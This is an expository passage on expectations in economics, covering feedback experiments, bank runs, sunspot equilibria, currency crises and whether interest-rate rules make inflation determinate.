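*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of Amsterdam in which people also had trouble with a slope near 1. Their earlier working paper, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), describes the design. The researchers divided 78 participants, most of them students, into 13 groups of six. In each of 50 periods, every participant predicted the next price, which the computer then calculated from the group's average prediction. More accurate predictions earned more money. Participants saw past prices and their own past predictions, but not the equation or anyone else's predictions.

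Six groups were in a market with *negative feedback*, like Muth's, where higher expectations lower the price. Seven were in a market with *positive feedback*, like a stock market, where investors who expect a higher price buy more and push it up. The rules were otherwise the same:

- Negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21) × (average prediction − 60) + noise
- Positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21) × (average prediction − 60) + noise

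The rational expectation is 60 in both markets. Both slopes, about −0.95 and +0.95, satisfy the E-stability condition and the stricter condition for naive learners, so theory predicts convergence in either case.

In the negative-feedback groups, prices swung widely at first, but in most groups the swings died out before the tenth period and prices then stayed close to 60. Participants in the positive-feedback groups agreed with each other much sooner, but on the wrong price. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) shows their predictions settling on a price of around 30 within two or three periods. The market price then moved slowly up and down around 60, and most groups were still some way from 60 for much of the session.

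The equations explain much of this difference. If everyone in the positive-feedback market predicts 30, the price is about 31.4. The prediction is only 1.4 too low, so it earns nearly the full reward and nobody has much reason to question it. If everyone in the negative-feedback market predicts 30, the price is about 88.6, and they all know at once that their predictions were wrong. Cautious correction also works far better with negative feedback. A group that moves its predictions halfway towards the latest price closes 41/42 of the gap to the equilibrium price in one period if feedback is negative, but only 1/42 if it is positive.

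Slow correction alone would move the price gradually towards 60 without overshooting. Hommes attributes the overshooting to participants who extrapolated recent trends. He and Mikhail Anufriev modelled people who choose among four simple forecasting rules and tend to switch to whichever has been most accurate lately. With positive feedback, the trend-following rules did well because other people's use of them kept the trend going. With negative feedback, any trend quickly reversed, and adaptive expectations did better. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) reports a similar difference when language models make the predictions. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, followed trends in positive-feedback markets but not in negative-feedback ones.

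The experiment undermines Muth's assumption that individual errors mostly cancel out. In both markets, on average more than 60 per cent of the squared prediction error was common to the whole group, although its members could not communicate. Muth had written that large correlated errors would require a different analysis. But the experiment is a limited test of real markets, because professional investors know more about what they trade than these students knew about their invented market, and 50 periods is a short time for prices to converge when the slope is 0.95. Heemeijer and colleagues suspected that the positive-feedback groups would eventually have reached a price of 60.

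### Forecast errors that someone could have predicted

Outside the laboratory, the most direct test of rational expectations is whether information forecasters already had can predict their errors. In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko applied this test to professional forecasts of American inflation. They found that when forecasters raised their average forecast, inflation usually exceeded the new forecast too, by a little over a tenth of a point for each tenth they had raised it. Someone who knew of this pattern could have improved on the average forecast.

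The pattern could arise even if every forecaster were rational. If each sees a different, imperfect piece of the news, each should react cautiously, and the average will lag behind events. Muth's paper contains a similar case, in which some firms receive news a period later than others and the average expectation gives too little weight to recent events. Stronger evidence against rationality comes from following individuals. In 2020 Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found that, for many economic series, individual forecasters tend to revise too far, so a forecaster's revision predicts their next error. Limited information cannot explain that, because forecasters know their own revisions.

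### The El Farol bar

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in 1994 that some situations have no rational expectation to learn. His example was El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable on a Thursday night unless it is crowded. Suppose 100 people each want to go if they expect fewer than 60 people there, and to stay at home if they expect more. If they all forecast 40, all 100 go, and if they all forecast 80, nobody does. Arthur concluded that their expectations must differ, because any forecast they share on either side of 60 proves badly wrong. He simulated people who each had several rules of thumb for forecasting attendance and used whichever had worked best recently. Attendance kept fluctuating around 60, and no single rule became dominant.

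Like the unemployment forecast at the 6 per cent threshold, the shared forecast fails because the outcome jumps from one extreme to the other. Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, replies that Arthur's people looked among the wrong kinds of forecast. At the critical level of attendance, everyone is indifferent between going and staying at home, so some can rationally go while others do not. Böhm proves that a constant forecast at this level can be approximately correct, to within one person in the example. If people choose at random when they are indifferent, a forecast can also be right on average.

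This answers the claim that no rational solution exists, but not Arthur's doubt about how people would find one. Indifferent people have no reason to go in exactly the right numbers, and nobody can settle on the correct forecast without knowing that the others will use it too. Böhm's solution depends on everyone agreeing on the forecast, or on an outside analyst recommending it. He also points out that if an empty bar is worse than an evening at home, a forecast that nobody will come is self-confirming.

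### Forecasting everyone's wealth

Moll objects to how much information rational expectations would require. In many recent models of the economy, households differ in income and wealth. The interest rate depends on how much each household saves, and therefore on the whole distribution of wealth. To predict interest rates, perhaps when considering a mortgage, a household with rational expectations must predict how that distribution will change. Even researchers with specialised computer methods struggle to solve the resulting equation, which some of them call the "Monster equation". Moll thinks it implausible that ordinary households solve it.

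Moll notes that Morgenstern made a similar complaint in 1935 about perfect foresight, the forerunner of rational expectations, because it required people to master economic theory. Muth defended rational expectations on the grounds that firms need only behave on average as if they had done the calculation. This is more plausible in a crop market, where farmers can average past prices, than in an economy that is seldom in the same state twice. A household could avoid forecasting interest rates by taking a fixed-rate mortgage, but the lender would then have to forecast them.

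The argument for keeping rational expectations is that it limits what an economist can assume about people's beliefs. In Muth's market, an economist free to choose any expectation can explain almost any price, for example by saying that farmers expected 50 if the price is 80, or 80 if it is 20. With rational expectations, the model predicts an average price of 60, which data could disprove. Sargent, whom Moll quotes, praised the assumption for removing people's beliefs as free variables without adding any new parameters.

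Moll accepts the need for discipline and sets three conditions for any replacement for rational expectations. It must make models easier to solve, fit the evidence on how people form expectations, and let beliefs change when policy does, so that the Lucas critique applies less strongly. He has no finished alternative, but he considers learning from past data a promising candidate. Someone who learns to forecast interest rates from past rates does not need to know anyone's wealth, and will still revise those forecasts, with some delay, after the central bank changes its behaviour.

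Rational expectations also constrains beliefs less than Muth's example suggests. His equation has a single solution, so the assumption determines what farmers expect. If a model has several solutions, each satisfies the assumption, and the economist again has to choose what people believe.

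## Several forecasts that would each come true

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built a model with two such solutions. A bank's depositors can rationally expect either a run or no run, and whichever they all expect will happen, although the bank's investments are equally sound in both cases.

### A sound bank that can still fail

Suppose 100 people each deposit 1, and the bank invests the whole 100. Each unit invested pays 1.5 next year, but only 1 if the bank has to sell it this year. Twenty-five depositors will need their money this year, though nobody knows beforehand which ones. The bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws this year, and everyone else shares whatever remains next year.

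If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 27.5. The other 72.5 grows to 108.75, so the 75 people who waited get 1.45 each. More generally, if n people withdraw this year, each person who waits gets

1.5 × (100 − 1.1n)/(100 − n),

or nothing if the withdrawals use up all the bank's assets.

| People who withdraw this year | Payoff to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 1.35 |
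| 72 | 1.11 |
| 73 | 1.09 |
| 90 | 0.15 |
| 91 or more | 0 |

Waiting pays less than 1.1 once about 73 people withdraw. Depositors who do not need their money early should therefore wait if they expect fewer withdrawals than that, and withdraw if they expect more. If everyone shares the same forecast f, the feedback function is

R(f) = 25 if f < 72.7, and R(f) = 100 if f > 72.7.

A forecast of 25 withdrawals comes true, and so does a forecast of 100. If all 100 people withdraw, the bank pays 1.1 to each of the first 90 in the queue and its last 1 to the next person, and the remaining nine get nothing. Everyone is still right to join the queue, because waiting would certainly pay nothing. The bank has *multiple equilibria*, meaning that each of several expectations would come true if everyone held it. Here R jumps up across the diagonal and there is a correct forecast on each side, whereas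 at the 6 per cent unemployment threshold R jumped down across it and no forecast was right.

Learning from experience would not always lead to the same equilibrium. Depositors who expect 30 withdrawals see 25, and those who expect 90 see 100, so each group moves towards the nearer equilibrium.

A forecaster who knows nothing about this bank can determine whether it survives if the depositors believe the forecast. Muth's claim that public predictions have little effect without inside information therefore does not hold here.

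The bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 to people who withdraw early, but then it would be no better than owning the investment directly. Someone who owns the investment gets 1 in an emergency and 1.5 otherwise. The bank offers 1.1 and 1.45, which a sufficiently cautious person prefers, but promising 1.1 exposes the bank to runs.

Diamond and Dybvig consider two ways of removing the bad equilibrium. The bank can announce that it will stop paying after, say, the 30th withdrawal. Even if 30 people withdraw, the others will get about 1.44 each, so nobody who can wait has a reason to run. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need cash. If 40 do, ten of them cannot withdraw any. The government can also insure deposits and raise a tax if it has to pay. If depositors trust the guarantee, they do not run, and when the number who need cash is known, the government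 never has to pay.

### Sunspots

Diamond and Dybvig suggested that depositors might choose between the two equilibria by watching something that everyone can see, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". Sunspots are a reference to William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who thought they caused business cycles by affecting harvests. Modern economists use the word for a signal that is unrelated to fundamentals, such as resources, technology and people's tastes, and that changes outcomes only because people expect it to.

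Costas Azariadis in 1981, and David Cass and Karl Shell in 1983, worked out the theory. In a *sunspot equilibrium*, people's expectations depend on the signal and are correct given the signal. Suppose the bank's depositors all run if a newspaper prints a gloomy horoscope, which it does in one year out of 100, and otherwise stay calm. They know the chance of a run when they deposit their money, and they forecast withdrawals exactly once the horoscope is out, so their forecasts fully satisfy rational expectations.

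Sunspots do not necessarily matter in every market. Suppose a buyer and a seller gain 20 between them from a trade. If both expect a high price, the seller gains 12 and the buyer 8. If both expect a low price, the seller gains 8 and the buyer 12. A coin toss decides which price they expect, so each gains 10 on average. If both are risk-averse, they would rather have 10 for certain, so the coin toss leaves them worse off than an even split, even though the total gain is still 20.

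Before the toss, they could agree that whoever gains more will pay the other 2. Each then gets 10 whatever the coin shows, and the sunspot no longer matters. Cass and Shell generalised this argument. If risk-averse people have the same beliefs about the signal, and can all insure against it in advance in otherwise perfect markets, it cannot affect what anyone consumes. Sunspots can matter if one of these conditions fails. For example, nobody can insure against a signal that appeared before they were born, and people who disagree about the odds will want to bet on the signal.

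This kind of insurance would not be enough for the bank, because a run also destroys output. Depositors receive 136.25 in total in a calm year and 100 in a run. Diamond and Dybvig note that a run leaves everyone worse off than if the bank had never existed, since people who hold the investment themselves are each sure of at least 1.

They add that people will still deposit if they think a run is unlikely enough, and how unlikely it must be depends on how much they value the bank's insurance. Suppose that a depositor's satisfaction from receiving an amount c is −1/c, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion, and that in a run the bank shares its 100 equally. People would then be better off joining this bank only if the chance of a run were below about 2 per cent. The once-a-century horoscope would not deter them, but one that caused a run every 20 years would.

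Sunspots can also move inflation under some interest-rate rules, which the next section covers.

### Belief as a fundamental

Sunspot theory does not explain why people pay attention to one signal rather than another, or how they come to agree on what it means. Since the 1990s, Roger Farmer has addressed this gap by making the rule people use to form beliefs part of the model, just like their tastes or the available technology. That rule determines the equilibrium, so the economist no longer has to choose one.

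In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Farmer and Bouchaud (2020) model a strong form of this idea. Each week an event either happens or does not, and the economy's resources and technology do not affect it. They suggest thinking of it as firms' decision to pay a dividend when confidence is high. Each person estimates the probability of the event, and the model sets the true probability equal to the average of these estimates. An economist who knew everything about tastes, technology and resources would still need to know people's beliefs to say how likely the event was.

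People then learn from what happens, each week moving their estimates about 2 per cent of the way towards 1 if the event occurred, or towards 0 if it did not. If the average estimate is 60 per cent, the event has a 60 per cent chance of happening. The average rises to about 60.8 per cent if it happens and falls to about 58.8 if it does not. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel out. This holds at any starting level, so learning alone does not pull opinion towards any particular value. In terms of the feedback function, R(f) = f, as it was for Palacio-Vera's trackers.

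Only deaths pull average opinion steadily back towards one half, and they do so slowly. People live for about 50 years on average, and a random newcomer replaces each person who dies. Opinion takes roughly 50 years to show its long-run pattern, but learners give little weight to anything that happened more than about a year ago, so nobody learns that pattern. People go on disagreeing, and their estimates typically differ from the average by about four percentage points.

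In the model, a betting market does not settle the disagreement, because the market price averages people's beliefs weighted by wealth, while the true probability is the unweighted average. People who make bold bets and get lucky become rich enough to distort the price. A poll that counted everyone equally would therefore give the correct probability when the market did not.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes the true probability equals the average belief. Farmer and Bouchaud report that many of their results also hold if the probability depends less directly on average belief, but it must still depend on belief. Experiments are needed to test whether people act on signals without content.

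### Announcements without content

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, claimed the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria, in which a signal unrelated to economic fundamentals affects the outcome because people expect it to. Five buyers and five sellers traded an invented good in ten four-minute periods. The good was worth more to buyers and cost sellers more if the market price came out at 150 or above than if it came out lower. Traders who expected a high price therefore had reason to bid and ask high, which produced a high price, and the same applied to low prices.

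Before each period the experimenters tossed a coin in public and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". Everyone knew that the coin had decided the forecast. In some sessions the traders submitted sealed bids and offers all at once, a single price cleared the market, and that price followed the coin every time. In other sessions they traded in a *double auction*, in which everyone sees bids and offers as they arrive, and the coin only sometimes had an effect. Duffy and Fisher attribute this to the extra information. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and anyone who could watch the bidding could try to move the price towards the one they preferred.

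The wording also mattered. When the experimenters replaced "high" and "low" with "sunshine" and "rain", the announcement had no effect even with sealed bids. A coin toss can coordinate people only if they all understand which action each result stands for.

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer used an even simpler game in *The Power of Sunspots*. Two players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were to each other. Without any signal, they settled on 50. When both saw the same random signal of 0 or 100, they followed it. Private signals that nearly always agreed also moved their choices, although in theory responding to such signals is not an equilibrium. A meaningless signal may therefore influence people even if they do not all see the same one.

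These experiments show that empty announcements can work, but not when. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, investigated this with a simplified Diamond–Dybvig bank. In each of 18 sessions, ten people played 50 rounds. In every round they each had 1 in the bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. The bank doubled whatever was left after the withdrawals and shared it among those who waited. The researchers varied only the promised payment for early withdrawal:

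| Promised payment | Withdrawals at which both choices pay the same | Average withdrawals after a "low" forecast | Average withdrawals after a "high" forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 1.54 | 3 | 3.30 | 8.39 |
| 1.82 | 1 | 8.09 | 8.78 |

At the start of each round the screen showed a forecast, such as "3 or more people will choose to withdraw" or that 3 or fewer would. In the instructions, the researchers told players that the computer chose these forecasts at random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did how many people would withdraw. In six practice rounds, however, the researchers had fixed the withdrawals so that every forecast came true.

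In theory, players could follow the forecasts in all three versions. But when the promised payment was 1.11, they ignored the forecasts and almost everyone waited. A player who waited could earn up to 2 and would lose by waiting only if nearly everyone else withdrew. When the payment was 1.82, players largely ignored the forecasts and most withdrew. Waiting could then gain them only 0.18, and it paid better only if nobody withdrew. The forecasts had a large effect only in the middle version, where players could not easily guess what the others would do. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2013), in *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures*, had already found an intermediate range in which outcomes varied widely without any announcements.

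Even in the middle version, only four of the six groups followed the forecasts throughout. In the other two, early forecasts of few withdrawals proved wrong because too many people still withdrew. Those groups eventually ignored the forecasts and ran every time. People's trust in an uninformative forecast thus depended on whether earlier ones had come true, which in turn depended on how many people had trusted them.

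In the three versions of the experiment, 20, 70 and 90 per cent of depositors had to wait for waiting to be the better choice. For the bank with 100 depositors the share is only about 27 per cent. These results therefore suggest that an empty rumour would seldom start a run there, but they come from groups of ten. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten isn’t large! Group size and coordination in a large-scale experiment*, found that when players were unsure what others would do, large groups always settled on running and never followed the announcements. A person in a large group may doubt that enough of the others will take a forecast of calm seriously. A random announcement may therefore not move a real bank's depositors back and forth between waiting and running, as it did some groups of ten.

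Evidence also comes from outside banking. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, set up a model economy in which each firm's productivity rose with average employment at the other firms. Participants often followed meaningless announcements, although some groups instead settled on steady high or low employment.

### A panic or a hidden weakness

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether expectations caused a crisis. An older theory holds that depositors run because the bank's investments have lost value and no longer cover its deposits. Such a run and a pure panic both produce queues and end with the bank failing. Even after a pure panic, the bank with 100 depositors would look insolvent, because it had promised 110 and its assets had fetched only 100. This is an *identification problem*, meaning that the available data fit either explanation.

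Researchers usually estimate how well measurable weaknesses predict bank failures and treat whatever is left unexplained as possible panic. Arifovic and Jiang cite work by Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason on American banks in the Great Depression. Weaknesses of individual banks and of the economy explained the risk of failure well in the crises of 1930 and 1931, but they did not explain its sharp rise in early 1933. Panic or some unmeasured weakness might have caused that rise.

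Currency crises raise the same problem. A government that fixes its exchange rate promises to buy its own currency at a set price, using its reserves of foreign money. In the first models of currency crises, from around 1980, the government kept printing money to cover its deficit, so the fixed rate was bound to collapse. Maurice Obstfeld developed a second generation of models in the 1990s, in which the government can keep the fixed rate but must decide whether doing so is worth the harm to the economy. If people expect a devaluation, lenders demand higher interest rates, which hurt borrowers and employment and give the government more reason to abandon the fixed rate. The government may then devalue only because people expected it to.

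Obstfeld illustrated this in 1996 with two traders, each holding 6 units of the local currency. Selling them to the government costs a trader 1. If the traders exhaust the government's reserves, foreign money becomes worth 50 per cent more in local currency. There are three cases:

- With reserves of 20, the traders cannot exhaust them even together, so neither attacks.
- With reserves of 6, either trader can exhaust them alone. A trader who attacks alone makes a profit of 2, and if both attack each makes 0.5, so both attack.
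- With reserves of 10, a trader who attacks alone loses 1, but if both attack each makes 1.5. Each should attack only if the other will.

Only the last case has two equilibria. An economist who sees a currency collapse when official statistics show government reserves of 10 could wrongly conclude that the attack was self-fulfilling. If the government had secretly promised 4 of the 10 to someone else, and the traders knew it, they would have attacked whatever they expected of each other.

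Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate in July 1997, at the start of the Asian financial crisis. Its central bank had already agreed to sell most of its reported dollar reserves at a later date through forward contracts, so an economist who relied on the published figure would have overestimated the country's ability to defend its currency. Economists still disagreed about what caused the wider crisis. Some, such as Giancarlo Corsetti, Paolo Pesenti and Nouriel Roubini, blamed weak fundamentals, while others, including Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs, emphasised self-fulfilling expectations.

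A close link between weak fundamentals and crises would not rule out panics either. In Obstfeld's example, a panic is impossible with reserves of 20 and possible with 10, so self-fulfilling attacks would also be more common in weaker countries. The theory of global games, covered in a later section, makes this link tighter by assuming that each trader has slightly different information.

Arifovic and Jiang avoided the identification problem by holding the bank's payoffs fixed and changing only the forecast. Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent is an announcement that changes expectations before any money is spent, such as the European Central Bank's promise during the euro crisis.

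## Interest-rate rules that exclude or create self-fulfilling inflation

How far sunspots can move inflation depends on the central bank's *policy rule*, the way it sets its interest rate in response to the economy.

### How strongly the bank responds

Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, explains the problem with a model of two equations. Prices adjust at once, and lenders always earn the same real return, say 1 per cent, so the nominal interest rate is 1 plus the inflation they expect next year. Suppose the central bank has an inflation target of 2 per cent. It sets its policy rate at 3 per cent when inflation is on target, and adds k points for each point of inflation above the target. Let π be the distance of inflation from the target this year, and E the distance people expect next year. Then

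policy rate = 3 + E (what lenders require),

policy rate = 3 + kπ (what the bank sets),

and so E = kπ.

Suppose k is 0.8 and inflation is one point above target. The bank sets a rate of 3.8 per cent, which is consistent with the lenders' equation only if they expect inflation to be 0.8 points above target next year. With rational expectations they are right on average, so without further surprises inflation will be 0.8 points above target next year and 0.64 the year after, gradually returning to target. Nothing in the model explains why inflation started a point too high. An event unrelated to the economy, such as a horoscope, could have raised it, and similar events could push it up or down every year, provided that these surprises average zero. All such paths satisfy both equations, so inflation is *indeterminate*. Sargent and Wallace reached this conclusion in 1975 for a bank that holds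 its rate fixed, the case k = 0.

If k is 1.5, one point of excess inflation leads to 1.5 points next year, 2.25 the year after, and nearly 58 after ten years. A path that starts below the target falls ever further below it. Only a path that is always on target stays near it. If people dismiss the runaway paths, a horoscope can no longer move inflation. The model and the policy rule then have *determinacy*, meaning they leave only one stable path for expectations. The *Taylor principle* is the advice to raise the policy rate by more than one point for each point of inflation. It is named after John Taylor, who in 1993 described the Fed's behaviour with a rule in which k is 1.5.

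### A threat to raise inflation

Central bankers usually defend the Taylor principle in another way. If the policy rate rises by more than inflation, the real interest rate rises, people spend less, and inflation comes down. This cannot happen in Cochrane's model, where the real rate never changes and a higher policy rate goes with higher expected inflation. It does happen in an older kind of model, such as one that Taylor used in 1999, in which inflation depends on its own past instead of on expectations. Suppose that each point by which the real rate exceeds 1 per cent takes half a point off next year's inflation. The same two policy rules then have opposite effects in the two models:

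| Model | Path of excess inflation if k = 0.8 | Path of excess inflation if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation depends on expectations | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 1, 1.5, 2.25 |
| Inflation depends on its past | 1, 1.1, 1.21 | 1, 0.75, 0.56 |

In the older model, each rule gives a single inflation path, and the Taylor principle makes that path return to the target. In the forward-looking model, the Taylor principle instead makes every path but one diverge from the target. Even a bank that cut its rate by 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation would achieve determinacy, because excess inflation would swing from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25. Cochrane shows that the same is true in the larger models that central banks use, in which prices move slowly and monetary policy affects output.

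Cochrane objects that nothing in economics excludes the runaway paths. In the two-equation model, people's real incomes are the same at 60 per cent inflation as at 2 per cent, so no household or firm has a reason to act differently. Hyperinflations have also happened, and Andolfatto (2013) points to Eduardo Loyo's interpretation of Brazil's as such a path. In Cochrane's view, a central bank that follows the Taylor principle selects the on-target path only by threatening to create ever higher inflation if people expect anything else. No single household can affect inflation, so none has a reason to respond to the threat, as an opponent in a two-player game might.

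Michael Woodford, whose 2003 book is a standard account of these models, argued that people would be unlikely to end up on a runaway path. Inflation can be slightly above target today only if people already expect it to be much further above target later, and expectations seldom change that much. Cochrane replies that small events can change expectations a great deal, as when someone sees a waiter trip and expects the whole stack of plates to crash. If a central bank were certain to respond to every rise in inflation in a way that produced more of it, hyperinflation would be a sensible forecast. He concludes that if this forecast seems absurd, people do not believe the model describes their world.

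Bennett McCallum proposed instead to keep only the equilibria that people could learn, a criterion that Cochrane reviews in an appendix. This fits well with the learning theory of Evans and Honkapohja. The equation E = kπ can be rearranged as π = E/k, a feedback function with slope 1/k. If k is 1.5 and people expect inflation to be one point above target next year, inflation this year is only 0.67 points above it, so people who correct their forecasts towards what they see move back to the target. If k is 0.8, the same expectation puts inflation 1.25 points above target, and they move away. On this account the Taylor principle works without a threat, provided people learn from their errors. The result is less secure if the bank sometimes departs from its rule and people cannot tell when it is doing so.

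Other economists have suggested adding an emergency policy to the rule. Woodford, drawing on work by Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff, proposed that in a hyperinflation the bank should offer to exchange money for a commodity at a fixed price. Suppose the government promises to do this once inflation reaches 50 per cent. Inflation would then climb to 50 per cent and stop, and people who had expected this would have been right, so stopping an inflation doesn't exclude the path that led to it.

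Cochrane finds that such proposals exclude the path only because they assume the bank also keeps to its interest-rate rule. With fixed prices the interest rate has to be 1 per cent, while the rule with k = 1.5 sets it at 75 per cent, so no market could clear. He describes this as a threat to "blow up the economy" and doubts that anyone believes governments would carry it out. He accepts that one version could work, in which the government commits to bringing prices back down to their starting level. Just before such a fall, cash would earn more than lending at any interest rate a market could offer, so nobody would lend and the path could not form. Britain did something similar when it returned to the gold standard at the old parity after wars.

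Cochrane prefers to explain the price level through the government's budget. Suppose the government owes 1,000 in bonds, and people expect its future surpluses to be worth 500 loaves of bread. If the government will not adjust taxes in response to the price level, a loaf must cost 2. At a price of 1, bondholders would feel richer than they are, and their extra spending would push the price up. This pressure exists even if the central bank holds its interest rate fixed. But he concedes that, in general, one cannot tell from data whether budgets determine prices or governments adjust their budgets to prices.

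### A second equilibrium with falling prices

Because of the effective lower bound, no central bank can follow the Taylor principle at every rate of inflation. *The Perils of Taylor Rules* (Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 1999) showed that this creates a second steady state. In the example with k = 1.5, the policy rate reaches zero when inflation is zero, and stays there if inflation is lower. A policy rate of zero and a real return of 1 per cent are consistent if prices fall by 1 per cent a year. If everyone expects this deflation, it happens, and the bank cannot cut its rate any further to prevent it.

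Inflation can move gradually from one steady state to the other. Suppose it is 1.9 per cent, just below the target. The distance from the target grows by half each year, so inflation is about 1.7 per cent after three years, 0.3 per cent after seven and −1 per cent after nine, where it stays. Because inflation remains bounded on this path, an economist who rejected only explosive paths would have to accept it.

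In simulations of a model with slow-moving prices, Benhabib and colleagues found paths on which inflation fluctuated around the target for a long time before ending in deflation. Someone who estimated the central bank's rule from data before the deflation might conclude that the rule was working. Output is also low in this unintended deflationary equilibrium, according to *Learning to Live in a Liquidity Trap* (Arifovic, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2018).

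Benhabib and colleagues, writing while prices were falling in Japan, concluded that a central bank that responds strongly to inflation near its target is more likely to end up in deflation than one that always responds weakly. A weak response also has a drawback. If a central bank held its rate at 3 per cent, the only steady state would be 2 per cent inflation, but sunspots could move inflation around that level every year.

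*Avoiding Liquidity Traps* (2002) suggested a remedy. The government would promise to cut taxes so sharply at low inflation that its real debt would grow without limit. Households would then hold more government debt than future taxes could cover and would try to spend it, so deflation could not be an equilibrium. Cochrane thinks this promise is feasible if people believe that the government would never raise taxes to repay the debt. But it should have prevented inflation from falling at all. When American interest rates were near zero and the budget deficit was around $1.5 trillion, he wrote that either the model was wrong or people did not believe such a promise.

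### Rules that react to forecasts

Monetary policy takes time to work, so a central bank has good reason to act on forecast inflation instead of waiting for actual inflation. Charles Carlstrom and Timothy Fuerst warn in *Monetary policy and self-fulfilling expectations* (2001) that doing so can make the economy vulnerable to sunspots again.

In the two-equation model, suppose the bank adds k points to the interest rate for each point by which *expected* inflation exceeds the target. If E is that expected excess, the bank sets a rate of 3 + kE, while lenders still require 3 + E. Unless k is 1, the two rates are equal only if E is zero, so everyone expects inflation to be on target next year. Neither equation contains this year's inflation, which can therefore be anything. A horoscope might raise prices by 3 per cent more than the bank wanted. Because the forecast for next year is still on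 target, the bank doesn't respond, and the same thing can happen next year. No value of k prevents this. In models where prices adjust slowly, the danger is smaller, and a forecast-based rule can give determinacy if k is above 1 but not too high.

Carlstrom and Fuerst recommend giving more weight to past inflation, which changes in expectations cannot alter. Purely backward-looking rules have problems too. In the two-equation model, suppose the bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point by which last year's inflation exceeded the target. If inflation was one point above target last year, people must expect it to be 1.5 points above target next year, whatever happens this year. Once inflation has missed the target, no path returns to it. Meyer-Gohde (2011), in *Monetary Policy, Determinacy, and the Natural Rate Hypothesis*, finds that neither a purely forward-looking nor a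 purely backward-looking inflation rule gives determinacy if output always returns to its normal level in the long run. Benhabib and colleagues found self-fulfilling cycles under backward-looking rules even in a model with slow-moving prices. It is therefore safest to read the advice as giving past inflation more weight, not as responding to it alone.

### Steering by other people's forecasts

A central bank might set its interest rate using private inflation forecasts rather than its own judgement, taking them from surveys of professionals or inferring them from financial asset prices. It would raise the rate whenever these forecasts were above target. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) shows that such a policy is usually inconsistent with rational expectations if the bank tries to keep the private forecast exactly on target.

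Suppose forecasters learn of wage agreements that will add 2 points to inflation unless the bank acts. If the bank is sure to offset the 2 points, they should forecast inflation on target. But the bank sets rates by the forecast, so it then does nothing, and inflation comes out 2 points too high. If they forecast inflation 2 points above target, the bank acts and inflation is on target, so that forecast is wrong too. The bank could use the forecast only because it contained information about wages. If the bank always kept inflation on target, accurate forecasts would always be on target too, and would no longer contain that information. The grain forecaster in an earlier example lost the weather signal in prices for much the same reason.

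A bank that responds strongly but not completely has a different difficulty. Let f be the private forecast, as a distance from the target, and suppose the bank's response lowers inflation by b points for each point of f. The feedback function is

R(f) = 2 − bf,

and the forecast that comes true is 2/(1 + b). With b = 1, forecasters expect an excess of 1 point, and they are right. With b = 9 they expect 0.2, so the policy works well, but the bank must now infer the whole 2-point problem from a forecast that has barely moved.

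Small errors in measuring the forecast then have large effects. If the survey shows 0.4 when forecasters really expect 0.2, the bank lowers inflation by 3.6 points, leaving it 1.6 points below target. If the survey shows zero, the bank does nothing and inflation is 2 points above target. Bernanke and Woodford also found that rules based on forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy. They concluded that private forecasts can inform a central bank, but it ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy. A bank with such a model can look at the wage agreements directly.

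### The Fed before and after 1979

American inflation rose from the mid-1960s, reached about 15 per cent in early 1980 and fell to about 6 per cent in 1982. In *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000) estimated how the Fed responded to expected inflation before and after Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979. Their main estimate of k for the earlier period was 0.83, so when expected inflation rose by a point, the Fed raised its rate by less than a point and the real rate fell. For the years under Volcker and his successor, Alan Greenspan, the estimates ranged from 2.15 to 3.13. In a model with slow-moving prices, the earlier rule allowed self-fulfilling inflation and the later one did not.

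This shows that sunspots could have raised inflation in the 1970s, but not that they did. Lubik and Schorfheide (2003), in *Testing for Indeterminacy*, looked for evidence of them by fitting a complete model to output, inflation and interest rates together. Indeterminacy tends to make the data more persistent, because a surprise that would vanish at once under determinacy can fade slowly, as on the path 1, 0.8, 0.64. They gave indeterminacy roughly even odds before seeing the data. Afterwards, they put its probability at almost 100 per cent for 1960–79 and at about 2 per cent or less for the years after 1982. The result was unclear for the whole period from 1979 to 1997, which includes Volcker's fight against inflation.

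Lubik and Schorfheide's estimates of how much sunspots contributed to inflation in the 1960s and 1970s depend heavily on their assumption about ordinary shocks, such as a jump in costs. Under indeterminacy, these shocks can also affect the economy in more than one way. When they assumed that the shocks worked much as they do under determinacy, sunspots explained between 50 and 90 per cent of the variation in inflation and interest rates. When they estimated the shocks' effects from the data instead, the share was at most about 15 per cent. The evidence favoured the second version by only about two to one, which is weak. They also warned that leaving a genuine source of persistence out of a model may produce false evidence of indeterminacy. A richer model did not change their conclusion about the years before 1979, but Castelnuovo and Fanelli (2011) note that different models have led to different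 answers.

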